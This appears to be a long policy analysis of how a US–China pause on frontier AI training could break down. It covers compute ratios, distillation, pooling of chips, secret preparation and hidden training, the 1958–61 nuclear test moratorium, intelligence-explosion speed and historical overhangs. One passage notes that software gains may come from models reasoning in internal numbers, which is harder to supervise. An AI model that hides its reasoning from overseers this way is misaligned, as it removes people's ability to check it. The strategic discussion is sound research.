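The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month lead. According to ChinaTalk, this estimate rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio of computing power, halving the lead is equivalent to taking the square root of that ratio. A 16-fold disadvantage becomes a fourfold one, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

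Other estimates are similar. IFP's 7 months comes from an unnamed American industry source, and American labs benefit from a high number because they want legal protection against copying. Hindustan Times quotes an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, in Washington, that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would make distillation worth a little under three to six months.

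The mechanism is plausible because in reinforcement learning a lab has to generate many failed attempts to find a few good ones, while a distiller collects only the good ones. Hindustan Times describes one of the experiments, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. A large gain for a weak model on one test doesn't show how much a near-frontier model would gain across all its skills, so the estimates in months rely on assumptions about that.

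Several writers think distillation has a smaller effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly ordinary work, in which a lab uses a strong model to clean and refine data it already has, and that the campaigns Anthropic described would have had very mixed results. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned, that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, and that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of compute. The point about reinforcement learning conflicts with the argument in Hindustan Times. Copying may give labs the results of reinforcement learning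 without improving their own training.

According to IFP, the smaller a Chinese model is relative to the American model it is distilled from, the less it learns. If a pause widened the compute gap, Chinese labs would train relatively smaller models, and distillation would recover less than half of the American lead.

Real evidence may come soon. American labs tightened their defences in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to about nine. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, the gap should eventually reach about 13 months. But Washington restricted chip rentals at nearly the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any widening.

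Access to American models could matter more to a restart than the length of the pause. At the middle growth rate, ending distillation is worth about 6.5 months to the United States, while two years of extra chip production starting in 2027 is worth one to five months. American labs could get much of the benefit of ending distillation by keeping their first post-pause models in-house.

### What the model leaves out

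The model assumes an H100e is equally useful everywhere. If Chinese labs reach 30% of their chips' rated speed and American labs 40%, the American advantage is a third larger at every date, which adds about 1.3 months at the middle growth rate. Better software for Huawei's chips would reduce this extra advantage.

It also assumes that both sides know the same methods. Labs learn from each other without copying outputs, through published papers, staff who change jobs, or the knowledge that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. This learning helps the trailing side more than the leader, and a pause would allow more time for it.

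The formula also leaves out research talent. The AI Futures Project considered what would happen if China ended up with two to four times as much of it as the United States, and concluded that compute would still decide the outcome, partly because researchers need chips to test their ideas. That argument would be weaker during a pause that banned experiments, because theory and code need few chips, so a country with more researchers could build up a larger backlog of ideas to try.

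The model also leaves out any change in American orders during the pause. With no American orders for two years, Nvidia's side of the model would stay at 14 million H100e while China's rose to 3.8 million, and the ratio would fall to 3.7. Cuts that deep are unlikely while customers keep buying inference, but the widening depends heavily on American companies continuing to pay for chips they may not use for training.

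The ratios count each country's chips as one pool, but no country runs its chips that way. The AI Futures Project started from a 5-to-1 American advantage in 2025 but still put China only three to six months behind, partly because it expected Beijing to gather its chips into a single project.

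## Whether concentration, secret preparation or AI-driven research could reverse the ranking

In nearly every version of the model, the United States has at least five times China's computing power unless it sells China a large share of its chips. But individual companies and government projects train the models, and one project can be better supplied or better prepared than you would expect from its country's total. China might win a short race with fewer chips if it concentrated them in one project or prepared in secret. It might also win if it started using AI for AI research slightly sooner and progress then became so fast that a small head start decided the outcome.

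### Pooling chips in one project

Both countries divide their AI chips among many companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Google, probably the best-supplied company, had about 15% and didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The group expected Beijing to start gathering chips in 2026 and to put two-thirds of China's chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while the leading American company's share grew to 15–20%. That company would have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States had five times as much as China.

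The effect of pooling follows from a simple formula:

project ratio = national ratio × leader's share of American chips ÷ pooled share of Chinese chips

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the United States has five times as much compute as China, the leading American company has 20–27% of American chips, and the Chinese project has 67% of Chinese chips. China would have needed to pool all its compute to match an American company that held 15% of the world's total.

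The forecast deliberately favoured China. It assumed that Washington would keep enforcing its chip controls badly, and that Beijing would nearly finish pooling compute by 2027 while American companies barely pooled theirs. Beijing has given little public sign of moving that fast, and its national platform for sharing compute exists to sell spare capacity.

The national ratio is also much higher now, at about 13 to 1 for the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about an eighth as much compute as the five American tech giants owned. If that proportion still holds and Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips, OpenAI would have about 2.4 times as much compute as the Chinese project. The two would have equal compute only if the national ratio fell to about 5.4 to 1.

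The next table shows what share of the chips in China a national project would need to match different American rivals. The last column again assumes that Chinese labs reach 30% of their chips' rated speed and American labs 40%. The 2026 rows assume that the American labs' compute grew as fast as the tech giants' did.

| American rival | H100e | Share of China's chips needed | Share needed at lower Chinese efficiency |
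|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 0.9 million | 48% | 64% |
| Half of OpenAI's chips, end of 2026 | 2.4 million | 81% | 109% |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2026 | 4.7 million | 163% | 217% |
| Half of the five leading labs' chips, end of 2026 | 8.3 million | 290% | 380% |

A year ago, Beijing could have matched the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research by taking between half and two-thirds of the chips in China. By the end of 2026, it would need nearly all of them, or more than the country has. Pooling these chips would also hurt China's largest internet companies, because the chips are already used for commercial work such as recommending videos to ByteDance's users.

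China would have much more trouble putting enough chips at one site than finding enough in total. In the example of a pause that collapses at the end of 2026, the American lab finishes training on day 165 and the Chinese national effort on day 366. To finish on day 165 as well, China would need about 880,000 H100e for both main training and reinforcement learning, which is only 30% of the chips on its soil. But for the main training, all of them would have to be at one site, which would be 11 times as large as Huawei's Horinger campus was in August.

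Suppose China pooled two-thirds of its chips but kept them where they are. The main run would stay at a site of 200,000 H100e. Reinforcement learning, which can use scattered sites, would take 20 days instead of 96. Training would end on day 290, two and a half months earlier than without pooling but still four months behind the United States.

The American lab in that example uses 500,000 H100e, about a third of what is installed at Colossus 2. If it used a million, it would finish on day 107, and China would need about 2.6 million H100e at one site to keep up. American labs can find those chips without a government order because they already rent from each other, as Anthropic does at Colossus 2.

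Washington could also force US companies to pool their compute. The AI Futures Project lists the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, among the tools for controlling compute. In one ending of its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the government uses the law to give the leading company most of its rivals' compute, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Companies would probably fight such an order in court, and Beijing could surely move faster, so China might have the larger single project for some months. If both countries pooled completely, though, the ratio between their projects would return to the national ratio of 13 to 1, instead of 2.4 to 1.

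Pooling chips would matter more after a long pause. The AI Futures Project expects a race in the 2030s to suit China better, because its factories could by then make large numbers of good chips. It thinks a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 under lax export controls, while strict controls could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. In the model of a five-year pause, if Huawei grows fast and the American grid expands slowly, the United States ends with about five times as many H100e as China. A Chinese project with two-thirds of its country's chips would then have slightly more H100e than an American company with an eighth of its country's, and two American labs would have to combine to regain the lead.

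Concentration therefore favors the follower, because it offsets part of the leader's advantage until the leader also concentrates. With today's stocks, it would narrow the gap but not reverse the ranking.

### Getting ready in secret

A lab can prepare to train even while training is banned. Engineers can write routines for new chips, check reinforcement learning tasks and move matching chips into one building. Most of this would look like ordinary work to an inspector. One government could order all of it while the other, trusting the pause to last, did not prepare.

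The closest precedent is the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped test explosions in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They relied on matching public pledges, without a treaty or inspectors. Both superpowers had hurried through large test series just before the halt. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

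The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume nuclear testing. Between 1 September and 4 November it carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Testing at that rate required a stock of finished devices and crews already at the test sites, so preparations must have started long before the announcement. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume.

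On 5 September, President John F. Kennedy ordered nuclear testing to resume, and on 15 September the United States fired its first test, a 2.6-kiloton device in a Nevada tunnel. Nine more American tests followed that year, all underground and mostly small. The weapons laboratories had kept working during the moratorium, and Los Alamos had run secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields. But the United States no longer had an organization for large tests in the Pacific, and it needed British permission to use Christmas Island. Its first atmospheric test came on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one.

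The Soviet head start brought gains but didn't change which side was ahead. Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet series had tried out new designs and improved Soviet weapons, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79. In October 1961, while the Soviet series was under way, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviets could deliver by striking first.

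The balance held because it rested on warheads, missiles and bombers, which both countries kept making. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. By outside estimates, the Soviet one grew from about 900 to 2,500. The American advantage was between 8 and 9 to 1 at both dates. The moratorium was comparable to an AI pause in which production continues, and the side with the larger stock and factories stayed ahead even though the other side prepared better and restarted first.

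In the earlier example, China needed 173 more days of computing than the American lab. Even if China had completed all its preparations before the pause collapsed, it would finish first only if the American lab took more than 173 days to begin its main run, rather than the 49 days assumed in the example. After two years of continued chip production, that threshold falls to 127 days.

Delays that long are possible. The United States took longer than either figure to restart atmospheric nuclear tests, but it had let that capacity lapse. An AI company that served customers throughout a pause would still have its chips running and many of its engineers on the payroll, and OpenAI resumed its frontier work 11 days after stopping it in September 2026. After the 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, the United States paid to keep its laboratories staffed and a Pacific base ready so that it could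 resume quickly. It could prepare similarly during an AI pause by keeping a large cluster wired for training and a team that practised on runs below the legal limit.

Secret training differs from secret preparation because a side that trains during the pause is ahead when it ends. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's inspectors would trace many chips through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, but the planners estimate that they would miss 1.5% of all chips. For the 2.9 million H100e inside China, that is about 43,500 H100e. Running for two years at 30% of their rated speed, these chips could do roughly 40% of the computing that a Chinese effort would need in the example.

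China might well be able to hide a larger share of its chips, because customer records are least useful for tracing smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e. If 200,000 of them stayed hidden and ran as one cluster, they could finish the whole job in a little over a year. The cluster's computers alone would draw around 300 MW, so it would be hard to hide, and splitting it into small sites would slow the main run. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up with the best American models if the United States halted alone and China could train openly with all its chips. A hidden project with a fraction of those chips would need longer.

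American companies could cheat too. The five tech giants should own 38 million H100e at the end of 2026. If 1.5% of that went missing, it would exceed the 500,000 H100e in the American lab's whole cluster. American cheating might come to light sooner than Chinese cheating, since several rival companies would have to keep the secret.

Secret preparation favors whichever side expects the pause to fail, which need not be the follower. It saves weeks or a few months, too little to make up for a large shortage of chips. Secret training helps whichever side can hide more compute, but there is too little evidence about hidden chips to say which side that is.

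### When AI does the research

In the example, the race ends when one side finishes a model that beats the best existing one. Many AI researchers think the real race would start then, because each side would use its new model to help build the next. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the research faster, and the cycle repeats. A successful nuclear test didn't speed up the design of the next bomb in this way. If the cycle were fast enough, a lead of a few weeks could become permanent.

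Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this idea to a broken pause. Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. Its argument starts from the AI Futures Project's own scenario, in which software progress slows from about 2030 while the world goes on building chips. The stock of compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, which makes it roughly 100 times as large. Slower growth multiplies it by about 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

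speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute) ≈ (growth in compute)^0.7

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Forethought compares the unused chips to dry tinder because they would speed up the explosion once it started.

Banned algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the countries in the deal would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also come to have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival might secretly start one and win within a week, and Forethought thinks this fear would tempt them to go first.

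The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It writes that an international deal can leave a lot of compute that isn't being used to improve AI, and that this excess "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes its answer, which is that each side could destroy the compute the other had built since the deal began. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, given the cost to its own economy. Both expect a broken deal to be dangerous if the new chips survive it.

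### Who gains from a faster explosion

A faster explosion doesn't by itself help the follower. The same rule that makes more compute speed up research would also make the side with more chips go faster. If both sides begin with the same methods, and the leader has R times as much compute and takes time T, then the follower takes T × R^0.7. To finish first, the follower would need a head start longer than

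T × (R^0.7 − 1)

The table applies this to three cases, assuming the leader would take one year without a pause. The first two use the ratios and chip growth from the model of a pause with constant chip output.

| Case | Compute ratio | Leader's time | Head start the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 7 | 1 year | 35 months |
| Two years of continued production | 16 | 4 months | 26 months |
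| Plan A breaks down in 2040, all chips intact | 1.75 | 14 hours | 7 hours |

The last ratio comes from Forethought's figures for Plan A, under which the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Before the deal, the shares are 80% and 8%. The head start needed falls from years to hours mainly because the explosion is faster and the two countries' shares of compute are closer. A two-year pause with export controls in place would instead widen the gap in compute.

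The 14-hour and 7-hour figures are rough extrapolations. The AI Futures Project made its estimate for modest changes in compute, and the table applies it across a factor of 10,000. Some work, such as successive rounds of reinforcement learning, also has to happen in sequence, and faulty chips need replacing by hand. If these steps meant that any explosion took at least several weeks, the leader's extra chips would help it less, and a head start of a week or two could decide a race between sides with nearly equal compute. That head start would still matter little against a 16-to-1 advantage.

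The AI Futures Project's work on research speed supports the same conclusion. The group modeled AI systems that multiplied the number of top-quality researchers by 1,000 and found that progress sped up only about 25-fold, because chips for experiments ran short. A Chinese lab would also need chips to run the automated researchers.

This is why Forethought's second worry matters more for the ranking than the speed of the explosion. Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute and, because all research would be public, in algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today, and Forethought thinks its industrial strength could plausibly make it dominant. If both sides did destroy the new chips, the compute ratio would return to about 10 to 1, but China would keep its knowledge of the algorithms and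 probably of the best chip designs.

Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive is disputed. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the plan puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that it would bring across-the-board dominance. The critic adds that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and so may see no need for a deal. A co-author of the plan replied that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but conceded that the case for China to join would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see the danger. That reply is more about incentives than speed. For the restart, the answer depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would go and how long it would take to turn better AI into military or economic power, and there is no direct evidence on either.

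Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop making chips and building chip factories, and to let AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave fewer chips to fuel a rapid scale-up and preserve most of the American advantage in compute, since a hardware freeze changes the ratio only through chip failures. But software gains may come from designs that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, which makes them harder to supervise. Algorithms also leak more easily than chips, so software progress would spread to secret projects, to the leader's disadvantage. Forethought still favors starting this way, because a government can add chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of chips people had come to depend on.

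According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks a complete halt would be unstable because countries need some continued progress and a share of its rewards to stay in an agreement.

### Whether technologies catch up after a pause

The dry tinder argument holds only if a technology can jump ahead once a ban ends by using everything that improved in the meantime. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. In December 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that uses historical trends to forecast AI, published *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The paper looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production series and from 21 detailed case studies. A true match would show steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, then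 rapid growth back to the old trend because some key input had kept improving.

The search found one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers developed the jet engine during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before levelling off below the prewar trend.

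The apparent size of the jump depends on the trend chosen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that jet cars made four jumps of 12 to 25 years ahead of trend when it fits separate lines to different periods, but none of more than ten years when it fits one line to the whole century. Few people spent much money on the record, so someone might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

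Other candidates fit less well. Fiber-optic cable capacity stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next design needed three changes at once, and nobody had banned it. US Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was a real ban with a clean end, but people drank less after it than before, and AI Impacts couldn't find cost figures. Supporters of nuclear power expect that looser rules might cut construction costs tenfold, but extending the 1960s cost trend to the present would predict a fall of about a millionfold, which nobody expects.

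AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and a group strong enough to pass a ban can usually extend it. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, and the rules that replaced the halt the next year were stricter than those before it. Investors and students also drift away from a banned field, and makers of the key input lose a customer, so the input improves more slowly.

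Most of these reasons apply poorly to a US–China pause that collapses. A government that thinks its rival is racing would have no reason to keep some of the rules. Chip makers would keep their customers if the pause allowed inference. Loss of skilled staff applies best, and it could hurt both countries.

Some readers disagreed with the conclusion in the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*. Some thought the cases did look like overhangs, and one argued that AI is different because a faster plane can't invent its successor, while an AI system might. Another suggested the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as an example, since it almost stopped battleship building while aircraft kept improving. That commenter calculated that the United States increased its number of aircraft carriers more than eightfold during the Second World War, giving smaller carriers less weight.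 But another commenter pointed out that the country built so many because it was at war. The person who ran the search looked at naval tonnage and found a pattern like an overhang for the United States and possibly Italy, but for no other great power, and judged the data too unreliable to use.

The nuclear moratorium is another possible case that the search didn't include. The nuclear powers carried out about 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959, and about 178 in 1962, more than in any other year. This looks like a partial catch-up, since the 1962 tests replaced only some of those they would have done at the 1958 rate. The number of tests also measures effort better than progress. Historical evidence is therefore a reason to doubt a full catch-up after an AI pause, but it is a weak guide to a technology that could speed up its own development.

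### How the ranking depends on catching up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays it by a year. In the other, labs jump to the level they would have reached without the pause. According to the post, the truth is probably somewhere in between, and one way to think about it is to ask how much worse a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, compute matters most and a jump is possible. If it would have been much worse, labs also need the years of experience.

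A lab that pauses alone loses its lead if progress resumes from where it stopped, but keeps most of it if the lab can jump to the level its chips and methods allow. After a mutual pause, both sides would restart with the old gap under the first model, while under the second the side with more chips would jump further. Neither model puts the follower ahead unless the pause has also evened out the inputs.

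China would benefit somewhat from limits on how much a lab can increase the size of its training runs at once. AI Impacts notes that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10^27 a year before. After a long pause, an American lab might have the chips for a run 100 times larger than any it had tried and still have to work up to it in stages, while a Chinese lab with fewer chips would face a smaller step. If the pause ended by agreement rather than collapse, the two governments could raise the limit on run size gradually, which would keep each stage within reach of both and make extra chips less useful for a time.

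AI-driven research favors the leader while it has a large compute advantage, because faster research lets it benefit from that advantage sooner. It favors the follower if the deal has nearly equalized chips and made all methods public, as Plan A would by 2040 and an open-trade pause with large chip sales could. In that case, a secret head start of a few weeks, or possibly much less, might be enough for either side to win.
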